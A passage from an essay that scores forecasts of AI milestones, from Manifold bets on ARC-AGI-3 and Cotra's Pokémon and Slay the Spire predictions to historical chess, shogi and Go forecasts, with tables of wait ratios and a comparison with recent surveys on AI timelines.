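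### Bets on ARC-AGI-3

Traders on Manifold began betting on the benchmark soon after it appeared. The market *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* pays out on "yes" if any model matches or beats the human baseline during the year, "as evaluated by the creators of the benchmark". The market's probability was 16% with about seven months of the year left. It had probably been much higher at first, because traders had earlier offered to bet on "no" at 66% and 60%, and later at 35%. These offers give only a rough idea of the earlier probability.

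Much of the early discussion was about what the question meant. Traders disagreed about whether the human baseline was an average or the second-best result, and some thought it was misleading to call that baseline 100%. When the foundation adopted the easier baseline in April, one trader sold a position on "no" because the rules had changed. Another expected the best score to be between 4% and 25% by the end of the year, which was far too low on either harness. A third put the chance of reaching the human baseline below 1%.

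The question's terms don't specify a harness, and the answer depends on which one counts. With the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra matched the human baseline of 100% in November. In the standard harness, the highest score by early December was Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2%. The creators ran and published both kinds of test, so "yes" is the more natural answer under the terms. But the people who bet in the spring knew that the official tests allowed no harness at the time, so they were probably forecasting the stricter event. The 16% forecast has a squared error of 0.71 if the answer is yes and 0.03 if it is no.

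A lower threshold avoided this problem. In about June, traders on Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* gave a 52% chance that a model would do so before 2027. Astra passed 50% in both harnesses almost four months before that deadline, so the squared gap was 0.23. The same traders gave only a 15% chance that it would happen before July, which was a good forecast. In the spring, traders on Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* put OpenAI at 32%, Anthropic at 26% and Google at 23%. The question's creator had not decided whether a model with extra software would qualify, but Astra's score in the standard harness made that decision unnecessary.

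### Pokémon and Slay the Spire

In mid-January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence, including two about games. Cotra gave about an 80% chance that, by the end of 2026, a model would match a typical ten-year-old at Pokémon or a similarly difficult video game. This forecast excluded models trained specially for the game and harnesses that gave more help than the one in *Claude Plays Pokémon*, a public stream that Anthropic started in February 2025. Cotra also gave about a 20% chance that a model would match a top player's win rate in Slay the Spire 2, a complex card game that had not yet been released.

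Cotra had good reason to limit the harness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, when Claude still had not finished the nearly identical Pokémon Red. But the independent engineer who ran Gemini's game had given it more help than Claude had, including a map of the areas it had explored, so the results did not show which model played better.

In August, Cotra reviewed the forecasts in a second post for Planned Obsolescence (2026) and judged that models had met the Pokémon milestone. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 had become the first Claude model to finish Pokémon Red, after about 112,000 steps over several months, which would be very slow for a child. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of the same game, in about 50 hours of play, which Cotra considered not far from a typical ten-year-old's time.

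Cotra also compared the computing involved, using rough estimates of 10^15 operations a second for a child's brain and 4 × 10^11 operations for each *token*, or piece of text, that a model processes. A child's brain would then perform 1.8 × 10^20 operations in 50 hours, as many as a model performs in processing 450 million tokens. Cotra concluded that Claude seemed to learn the game more efficiently than a child. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, and the comparison leaves out everything the model had learned before it started the game.

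That earlier learning makes Pokémon a poor test of whether a model can pick up a new game. People have published guides to it since the 1990s, and a model trained on them starts with information about the map and the best strategies. GPT-5.6 Sol had also finished FireRed by July, when it scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness explains some of that contrast, since Sol improved under OpenAI's settings, but prior exposure to Pokémon probably explains some of it too. Cotra's milestone did not exclude such exposure, so the forecast still counts as correct, with a squared gap of 0.04.

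The Slay the Spire forecast was stricter. It was for a model that had not read guides to the game and had a generic harness, but would get some time to learn, as a person would. The January post compared the model with "a top player", and the August review compared it with a top player who has had 50 hours of practice, which is a clearer and probably easier standard.

Models were well short of either standard in August. In one project, they won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one, even though the project had designed its harness for the game. If their true win rate at the higher difficulty were above about 13%, the chance of losing all 21 would be below 5%. Cotra thought a top player with 50 hours of experience would do much better.

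GPT-6 Astra appeared three weeks after the review, so the August results may understate what models can do now. However, success on ARC-AGI-3 would not necessarily carry over to Slay the Spire. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and no chance, and most take a person only a few minutes. In Slay the Spire, the cards and opponents vary between attempts, and it may not be clear until much later whether an early choice was good. The forecast stays open until 31 December 2026.

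| Forecaster | When (2026) | Forecast | Status in early December | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | January | 80%: Pokémon at a ten-year-old's level in 2026 | Met by June | 0.04 |
| Cotra | January | 20%: a top player's win rate in Slay the Spire 2 in 2026 | Open; not met by August | 0.04 if not met, 0.64 if met |
| Manifold | Spring | 16%: human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 | Met with the provider's harness, open with the standard one | 0.71 if met, 0.03 if not |
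| Manifold | About June | 52%: 50% on ARC-AGI-3 before 2027 | Met in September | 0.23 |

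## Errors that recur across the games

Many recent forecasts about language models were probabilities, but most people who predicted earlier game results named a date. The wait ratio puts the dates for different games on one scale.

### Twenty-four dated forecasts

The table below covers forecasts with a named forecaster, a date or number of years, and a source close to the original. It leaves out forecasts about solving a game, which is a different task from beating people, and StarCraft, where the ratio depends too heavily on what counts as a win.

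In a debate on Moscow television, described in a 1963 report that Winter reprints in *Chess and Computers*, the grandmaster Yuri Averbakh said that machines would compete with masters and even grandmasters in about 35 years. In June 1989 John McCarthy wrote that a program able to beat the world champion seemed plausible within ten years. COMPUTE!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) reported that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery expected a computer champion within four years.

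"Authors" are people known for building game programs, and "researchers" are other computer scientists. The last column shows whether programs had reached strong amateur level when the forecaster spoke. That level is a rating of 2000 in chess, which programs reached in 1979, and amateur 1-dan in shogi and Go, which they reached in 1995 and 2009. Bridge and poker programs had roughly reached strong amateur level by the time of the forecasts listed.

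| Forecaster | Role | Game | Year | Predicted | Outcome | Wait ratio | Strong amateur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ginsberg | Author | Bridge | 2001 | 2003 | Open | At most 0.08 | Yes |
| Martel | Researcher | Bridge | 1997 | 2003 | Open | At most 0.21 | Yes |
| Simon and Newell | Researchers | Chess | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | 0.25 | No |
| Papert | Researcher | Chess (beating Levy) | About 1969 | 1974 | 1989 | 0.25 | No |
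| Hsu and colleagues | Authors | Chess | 1990 | 1992 | 1997 | 0.29 | Yes |
| Matsubara and colleagues | Researchers | Shogi | 2007 | 2010 | 2017 | 0.30 | Yes |
| McCarthy and Michie | Researchers | Chess (beating Levy) | 1968 | 1978 | 1989 | 0.48 | No |
| Adams | Other | Chess | 1990 | 1994 | 1997 | 0.57 | Yes |
| Spice and Watts | Other | Poker | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Hsu | Author | Chess | 1989 | 1994 | 1997 | 0.63 | Yes |
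| Matsubara | Researcher | Shogi | About 2011 | 2015 | 2017 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Levy | Player | Chess | 1986 | 1994 | 1997 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Kaufman | Author | Chess | 1989 | 1995 | 1997 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Cook | Other | Go (beating Tromp) | 1997 | 2010 | 2012 | 0.87 | No |
| Habu | Player | Shogi | 1996 | 2015 | 2017 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Hsu | Author | Go | 2007 | 2017 | 2016 | 1.1 | No |
| Kurzweil | Other | Chess | 1990 | 1998 | 1997 | 1.1 | Yes |
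| McCarthy | Researcher | Chess | 1989 | 1999 | 1997 | 1.3 | Yes |
| Hyatt | Author | Chess | 1989 | 2000 | 1997 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Averbakh | Player | Chess (beating a grandmaster) | 1963 | 1998 | 1988 | 1.4 | No |
| Levy | Player | Chess | 1989 | 2014 | 1997 | 3.1 | Yes |
| Coulom | Author | Go | 2014 | 2024 | 2016 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Hut | Other | Go | 1997 | 2097 or later | 2016 | At least 5.3 | No |
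| Hyatt | Author | Chess | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 1997 | 5.5 (midpoint) | Yes |

Levy's 1986 forecast appears with the date 1994 because that account of it predates the outcome.

| Group | Forecasts | Median ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24 | 0.74 | 0.08 or less to 5.5 |
| Researchers | 7 | 0.30 | 0.21 or less to 1.3 |
| Program authors | 8 | 0.91 | 0.08 or less to 5.5 |
| Players | 4 | 1.1 | 0.73 to 3.1 |
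| Others | 5 | 0.87 | 0.57 to 5.3 |
| Before strong amateur level | 7 | 0.87 | 0.25 to 5.3 |
| After strong amateur level | 17 | 0.73 | 0.08 or less to 5.5 |

Fifteen of the 24 forecasts were too early, and the ratio of predicted to actual wait was between about 0.4 and 1.3 for the middle half. Researchers seem much more optimistic than program authors mostly because they made their forecasts longer before the machines won. The two groups predicted similar waits, with a median of six years for researchers and about eight for program authors, but the median actual wait was 20 years for researchers and eight for program authors.

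The 24 forecasts are also far from independent, since eleven of them concern the 1997 Deep Blue match. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the date when programs surpassed people at 2006, because the best program's rating then passed the best human's. Using 2006 for those eleven lowers the overall median from 0.74 to 0.54. Adding three StarCraft forecasts by Churchill and Song, and counting AlphaStar's win over MaNa as the outcome, would instead raise the median to 0.87.

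### How much selection could explain

If the table is missing six forecasts that predicted too late a date, adding them would make the numbers of early and late errors equal. For the researchers' forecasts alone, it would take five. That many could easily be missing. In a 2016 review, Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no timeline, and he suggested that sceptics may have had less reason to write one down.

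The players' median leaves out everyone who said "never". In the 1963 debate, the former world champion Vasily Smyslov compared chess to music and said a machine could not play it better than a person. Kasparov told a French magazine in 1989, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" Counting their predictions as infinitely long waits would raise the median from 1.1 to 2.1.

Sets of forecasts that were not selected in hindsight erred in different directions. The median of the 43 answers in the 1989 Edmonton chess poll was about three years late. All six wrong predictions in van den Herik and his colleagues' tables for 2000 and 2010 were too early. The evidence for a general bias toward early dates is therefore weak, although the early dates given by AI's founders are well documented.

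A simpler mistake, a misread spreadsheet column, spoiled an earlier comparison of experts with non-experts. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and reported that those of experts and non-experts were indistinguishable. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight options, but the paper had treated it as a list of experts. Five people, including Kurzweil and I. J. Good, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title on his own site, and noted that Grace could find the mistake because the data were public. The 2014 article by Armstrong and colleagues still contains the original finding.

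When Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the forecasters' occupations, half of those by people outside AI and futurism were for dates more than 75 years ahead, compared with 23% of those by AI researchers and 8% of those by researchers who worked specifically on general AI. He warned that the data were very sparse. They also came from a narrow range of people. Muehlhauser traced about 70% of 65 forecasts from the same collection to the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and people one blogger had interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

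### Optimism in a young field

The founders' chess forecasts are the main evidence that people expect success too soon when a field is new, and Bellman's forecast for solving checkers was off by a similar ratio. An even bolder claim appeared in January 1952, when a British chess magazine reported that a designer of a 500-pound computer said it could play unbeatable chess. The president of another computer company offered to bet $1,000 on beating it over 20 games, but the challenge was hastily declined on the grounds that the machine was needed for defence work.

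But the table doesn't support a general rule. Forecasts from before programs reached strong amateur level have a higher median ratio than later ones. The three early forecasts by AI researchers all have ratios below 0.5, while the other four early forecasts range from 0.87 to 5.3. The anonymous 1974 forecast also gave a date for amateur-level shogi that was far too late. In 1963 the chess writers Horowitz and Rothenberg expected people to keep the world championship "for centuries to come", unless someone built a "fantastic superspeed electronic brain". Their forecast wasn't optimistic about machines, but it is hard to score because Deep Blue arguably met that condition.

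Muehlhauser agrees that many of the field's founders were too optimistic but thinks later accounts exaggerate how much. He places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. One of the best-known examples is Simon's 1960 statement that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involved rough physical surroundings or face-to-face interaction. Muehlhauser also finds that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. Accounts that treat it as another failed prediction of human-level AI therefore overstate the number of failures.

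### Pessimism after a setback

Muehlhauser reports that by the mid-1970s most AI researchers had learned to guard against their earlier optimism. But failed forecasts did not always make people too cautious. McCarthy had lost his bet with Levy, yet his 1989 forecast was only two years late. Van den Herik also stayed optimistic after his first table was wrong about awari and bridge.

The forecasters who became too pessimistic had usually run into a technical problem. In 1989 Hyatt expected a wait of 11 years, but in 1993, after struggling with one kind of pawn, he expected 17 to 27 years. Coulom gave his estimate for Go after two years of slow progress. Hyatt's newsgroup discussion, preserved by Phelps and Whitley, suggests that others had also become more pessimistic. Seven people, including Hyatt, gave a date for a win over the champion or said "never", and their median was 2008, eight years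 later than the median in the 1989 poll. However, only Hyatt is known to have answered both times, and seven volunteers are a small sample.

Levy's views changed for different reasons. In Sports Illustrated's *Let's Go Big Beige Machine* (1977), a year before he won his bet, he said he would "need odds the next time". In a 1979 interview in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he said he first took the programs seriously in 1974, when one sacrificed a piece for a long-term advantage, and that he was now certain a computer would eventually be champion. He had changed his mind on good evidence while he was still winning, so his later forecast of 2014 is harder to explain as a reaction to failure.

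### The last public games

Keene (1988) admitted in *Henceforward*, a December chess column in the Spectator, that he had never truly believed computers would defeat grandmasters until Deep Thought did. Lee Sedol made a similar mistake with AlphaGo, as did the poker professionals who based their expectations of Libratus on Claudico.

Old games are more misleading when the program is improving quickly. A chess program that gained 50 rating points a year would gain about 21 in five months, enough to raise its expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to 53%. A player could safely ignore a gain that small, but not the gain AlphaGo made in the five months between its matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol.

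Public games can also understate how strong a program is at the time. Kasparov beat an experimental six-processor Deep Thought in October 1989. Because that version had defects, its makers used a slower, two-processor machine against Karpov four months later. It blundered away a drawn position, a mistake that Hsu and colleagues thought a stable six-processor machine would have avoided. Forecasters can also overestimate a program, as those on Metaculus did when they gave Lee only a 25% chance of winning any of his last three games.

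### Trends and new methods

Extending a trend was one of the better ways to forecast these games. Levy's 1986 graph missed by three years and Kurzweil's estimate by one. The Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go as of 2011 and predicted that programs would overtake people in 2015, which was one year early. The table omits his forecast because only a second-hand account is available. This small sample is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that models usually predict better than expert judgement alone. Brundage's successful Atari forecasts for 2017 also came from extending graphs, which Brundage had first done in early 2016 with both straight and exponential lines.

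Changes of method disrupted these trends less than one might expect. In Go, straight-line forecasts made in 2014 were off by only one to three years. In chess, most programmers gave up imitating human reasoning in the 1970s in favour of searching everything. In 1987 ChipTest, Deep Thought's predecessor, beat the leading programs by searching deeper wherever it found only one good reply. Hsu and colleagues wrote that this ended "the reign of pure brute force", but ratings kept rising at about the same pace. In shogi, learned evaluation sped up progress, but the date Habu predicted was still not far wrong.

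A new method therefore makes an extrapolation wrong only if it changes the speed of progress enough. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 did change that much, whether because of a new method or something else, since neither a straight line nor an exponential curve would have come close to the September 2026 score. A more serious mistake is to assume that future programs will have the same weaknesses as current ones. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes the same mistake among economists, who expected future AI to be just a better version of the prediction systems of the mid-2010s. Hsu avoided this mistake when he predicted the date for Go, but made it when he expected exhaustive search to win.

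In his interview with the Computer History Museum, Levy said that chess programs improved every year mainly because annual tournaments, which began in 1970, let programmers exchange ideas between rounds. Shogi also had a regular computer championship. Go programmers met and compared programs too, but the 2015 jump in playing strength happened inside a company that kept its first win secret for over three months, so outsiders had no new results to add to their graphs.

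### Thinking that a game requires a mind

Many of AI's founders believed that a program that played great chess would reveal the principles of all intelligence. Muehlhauser suggests that this belief made them more optimistic. Hofstadter held a similar view of chess but drew a cautious conclusion. Kasparov took the idea further in a 1989 interview, saying that no program would ever surpass human intelligence, including intuition and imagination, and asking whether the interviewer could see a machine writing a novel or poetry.

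The assumption that a machine would need general intelligence to become chess champion could make a forecast either too early or too late. People who thought general intelligence was near expected a machine champion soon, while those who thought machines would never have it ruled one out. Both groups were wrong because Deep Blue beat the world champion without general intelligence.

Some people saw this at the time. Bobby Fischer wrote in a boys' magazine in 1968 that a computer could eventually become champion, since "it can't be as hard as getting a man on the moon". After Winter published Kasparov's remarks, a reader named Bob Meadley objected that a program might play soundly without any originality, as some dull human champions had. Winter asked whether programs might calculate so well that their poor long-term planning would not matter, which is roughly what happened. Smyslov changed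 his mind in 2004, after a computer found many mistakes in a game he considered one of his best.

Forecasters also tend to judge how hard a game will be for a program by how hard they find it themselves. This worked fairly well for the classic board games, since programs beat the best players at checkers, then chess, then Go. It failed when different things were hard for people and for programs, as with the unfamiliar towers in Angry Birds. Lim Yo-hwan argued that StarCraft requires more adaptation than Go, but he overlooked how much a program gains from precise control of its units. Allis did better by asking what human experts knew and whether more search could replace that knowledge.

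### Who pays for the attempt

The forecasts for bridge and Angry Birds were too early, perhaps because no large organisation was willing to work on either game. Coulom's forecast for Go was too late because he judged from what small teams had achieved. Hsu and Song assumed a large investment and got the timing about right, at least if AlphaStar's win over MaNa counts as fulfilling Song's forecast.

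Funding also made chess hard to predict. Levy recalled meeting people in 1972 who were writing a chess program in secret and didn't dare enter it in a tournament, because their university would have accused them of wasting computer time. The Edmonton poll took place in May 1989, several months before IBM began the project that produced Deep Blue, so a respondent who answered 2000 could not have known that a large company would build a special machine for chess.

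Money was not always decisive, though, and small groups could make large advances when a better method mattered more than computing power. The parts for ChipTest were worth at most $1,000, and Deep Thought started with about $5,000, although the makers had access to government-funded chip production. Within a few years Deep Thought was beating grandmasters. In shogi, Hoki wrote Bonanza as a newcomer to the field. In chess and Go, however, it took a company to beat the champion.

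### Ten years, whenever asked

Five of the 24 forecasts in the table named ten years or "within ten years":

| Forecaster | Year | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | 40 years |
| McCarthy and Michie | 1968 | 21 years |
| McCarthy | 1989 | 8 years |
| Hsu | 2007 | 9 years |
| Coulom | 2014 | 2 years |

Someone who always says "ten years" will be too early when the event is more than ten years away and too late when it is less. The eleven forecasts of a computer chess champion fit this pattern. The ratio of predicted to actual wait was 0.25 for Simon and Newell, 0.73 for Levy in 1986, and a median of 1.1 for the nine forecasts made from 1989 onward. The ratio could therefore have risen without forecasters becoming more pessimistic.

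Armstrong and Sotala found a similar habit in forecasts of human-level AI, where the most common answer was 15 to 25 years. The 2022 repeat of the 2016 survey gives more direct evidence for games, because the median date for the eight game tasks moved five and a half years later over those six years. But the predicted wait isn't always the same. Hyatt's roughly doubled between 1989 and 1993, and the Edmonton respondents' answers on a single day ranged from five years to "never". People seem most likely to give a habitual answer when they have no trend to extend and no project to judge.

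### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts has also measured how long programs took to pass through the range of human ability, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) covers checkers, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) covers Go.

| Game | Beginner level | Top level | Years |
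|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| Checkers | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional) | About 21 |

These figures are rough. The start date for chess comes from a graph with no stated source, the early Go ratings are informed guesses, and the StarCraft start date comes from private conversations with programmers. The end dates also use different standards. Chess ends when a program's rating passed every human's, whereas checkers ends with six draws against Tinsley. If the end date were Deep Blue's win instead, the figure for chess would be 40 years. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project inspired by the AI Impacts work, also found that nobody knows when some programs passed the average person, because their developers tested them only against experts.

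The last part of the range, from strong amateur level to beating the champion, matters more for forecasting. It took programs 18 years in chess and 22 in shogi, but only seven in Go. If a player had predicted every year during that period that no program would beat the champion within the next five years, the prediction would have been right in 13 of 18 years in chess, 17 of 22 in shogi, and only two of seven in Go.

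When programs cross the range of human skill slowly, forecasters have more data and time to correct themselves, but players who say "not yet" also keep being right for longer. After Kasparov said in 1989 that he would never lose to a machine, more than six years passed before one beat him at tournament speed. When programs improve quickly, players may see only one or two public results before the champion loses. AI Impacts (2020) found that programs for classifying images, which is not a game, went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in just three years. Angry Birds can't be classed as slow or fast, because no large lab made a serious attempt at it and it is unclear how quickly programs could have improved.

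## Whether the record of game forecasts bears on AI timelines

People who argue about when machines will match humans at most kinds of work often cite the old forecasts about games. Others doubt that the comparison is useful, and each premise offered on either side is only partly true. Those who find it useful say that much the same kinds of people make both forecasts and are misled by the same temptations, and that few other forecasts about AI are old enough to score. Those who doubt it reply that a game has fixed rules, a clear winner and easy opportunities for practice, while "human-level AI" has none of these.

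### How far the comparison holds

Some forecasters, including Simon and Kurzweil, made dated forecasts about both chess and general AI. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast that a model would play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old, came third among 421 people in a survey of forecasts about AI progress in 2025, which Epoch AI analysed. But the game record also includes champions predicting their own defeat, and there is no equivalent group for general AI. *Superforecasters*, people chosen for an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, are common in recent surveys but almost absent from the older game record.

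People forecasting AI progress face much the same temptations as those who forecast games. Many Go experts judged future programs by the weaknesses of current ones. Epoch AI found similar reasoning when it read the explanations that a few dozen of the 2025 forecasters had written for their predictions. On a cybersecurity test where the forecasters had underestimated progress, several had mentioned how hard the test looked instead of extending the trend in its scores.

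Dozens of AI forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue can now be scored too, but they cover waits of only one to three years. Game forecasts cover waits of up to 40 years, so they are still nearly the only evidence for judging a forecast about 2050. However, only four of the 24 dated game forecasts predicted a wait of 20 years or more.

However, "a clear winner" describes Deep Blue's result much better than AlphaStar's. AI Impacts' *Atari early* acknowledges that the 2016 survey's wording about "all Atari games" was also ambiguous. Some milestones outside games are clearer, such as a gold-medal score at a mathematics olympiad.

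No clear win can settle whether human-level AI has arrived, as it can in a game. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey, LEAP, of computer scientists, economists and technologists. The survey gets around this problem by asking whether most panel members will agree that such a system exists. That makes the question answerable, but people can easily misread the results. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found an error in how the institute had presented a question that depended on the panel's later judgment, and the institute revised its report.

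The strongest objection to applying the game record to AI timelines is that computers can practise games so easily. AlphaGo could play millions of games against itself because a computer can tell who won. A computer can also check a formal proof or run a program against tests, so mathematics and programming resemble games in this respect, while managing a hospital does not. If this difference matters, forecasters who became cautious after seeing slow progress in other fields should have been too cautious about mathematics and programming, and recent results mostly fit that prediction.

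### The 2022 tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 of 172 questions to resolve. Four outcomes concerned AI: scores on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY), and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

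| What happened | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad, the squared gap between forecast and outcome was 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts, so both groups would have done far better by forecasting 50%. The olympiad is also among the most game-like parts of mathematics, with set problems, a time limit and marks.

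The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. The participants underestimated progress in software, but they were not cautious about technology in general, because they overestimated progress in industrial equipment.

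Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's answers did much better, but it still did not beat the trend rule. This agrees with the record of game forecasts, in which extending a trend was one of the better methods. The result is less impressive than it seems, because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

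### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran its survey around the end of 2024, recruiting mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so as a group they expected much faster progress than the 2022 participants did.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
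|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
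| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were nearly exact on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. An average of 81% of these ranges contained it on the five benchmarks, which is very good calibration, but only 58% did for revenue.

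The FrontierMath result makes the forecasters look somewhat more accurate than they were. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that was already above the median forecast that earlier respondents had given for a year later. The overall median was accurate, but it combined forecasts from before the announcement that were much too low with forecasts from after it that were slightly too high.

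Respondents underestimated revenue for a different reason. Many assumed it would keep growing two to three times a year, and extending a trend this way is usually sound, but revenue grew almost fivefold. OpenAI also raised its rating of the risk that its models could help make biological and similar weapons from medium to high, which respondents had given only a 30% chance. Neither revenue nor help with weapons has the fixed rules of a game, so AI has also exceeded forecasts in areas where it can't obviously practice easily.

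### LEAP's early misses and Todd's scores

LEAP began in 2025, and AI progress exceeded some of its forecasts almost at once. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast AI scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed. This was five years earlier than the median expert expected, although the score represents five problems out of 15.

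The panel also underestimated the pace of progress on *time horizon*, a measure from METR, a group that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In April and May 2026, when the best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year. Before the survey closed, a model reached 3.1 hours.

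Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, though AI experts also underestimated it. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, scored his own forecasts too. He had expected a top score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected, but the best score had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two had passed that figure by July.

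The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054, a wait of about 30 years. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If that result holds, the actual wait was two years, counting calendar years as for the games, and the wait ratio is 15, compared with a maximum of 5.5 in the game table.

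Todd had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He says his forecasts were too slow mostly because a faster trend had begun in 2024 and he didn't know whether it would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Yet he and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP by now. They also predicted that 4% of work tasks would be done with AI at the end of 2025, not far from the actual 5.7%.

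### Where forecasters expected too much

The best-documented overestimates come from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. A steady pace of 65% equals a wait ratio of 0.65. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. But its revenue figure for the leading company at that time was slightly too low.

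Todd found that AI company leaders were also a little too optimistic. He suggests that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months, which implies wait ratios from 1 down to 0.33. Public figures look much worse in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and counted four as misses, including predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site is meant to collect the loudest predictions, so it has the same selection problem as lists of famous quotations about chess.

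Almost all the recent underestimates in surveys concern the same few years and the same family of models, so a single development, such as models that reason at length before answering, could have made dozens of forecasts wrong together. Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* warns that treating such questions as independent overstates the evidence. The surveys clearly show that most people underestimated AI from 2022 to 2026, but they are much weaker evidence that people always will, especially since respondents to the 2016 survey expected AI to master several game tasks sooner than it did.

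### Do accurate forecasters have better timelines?

Two of these projects found little relationship between people's accuracy on short-term forecasts and their long-term views about AI. A strong relationship could have helped in choosing between those views, if skill at short forecasts carries over to long ones. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and views about long-term risks were all close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as people who expected it later. The later group scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

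These are the most direct tests of transfer available, but they are fairly weak. The tournament compared accuracy with beliefs about catastrophes, which depend on much more than the speed of AI progress, and the AI Digest covered only one year. One reason for the null result is that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades without necessarily expecting slow progress on tests. A good record on games would have the same limitation, since Hofstadter and McCarthy could have agreed on the date of Deep Blue's win and still drawn opposite conclusions from it.

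### Montezuma's Revenge in a question about general AI

One widely quoted timeline depends directly on a game. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked forecasters on Metaculus for the date when someone would publicly announce such a system. The early wording, reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), requires one system to meet four criteria:

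1. It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest in which judges try to tell programs from people by conversation.
2. It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to.
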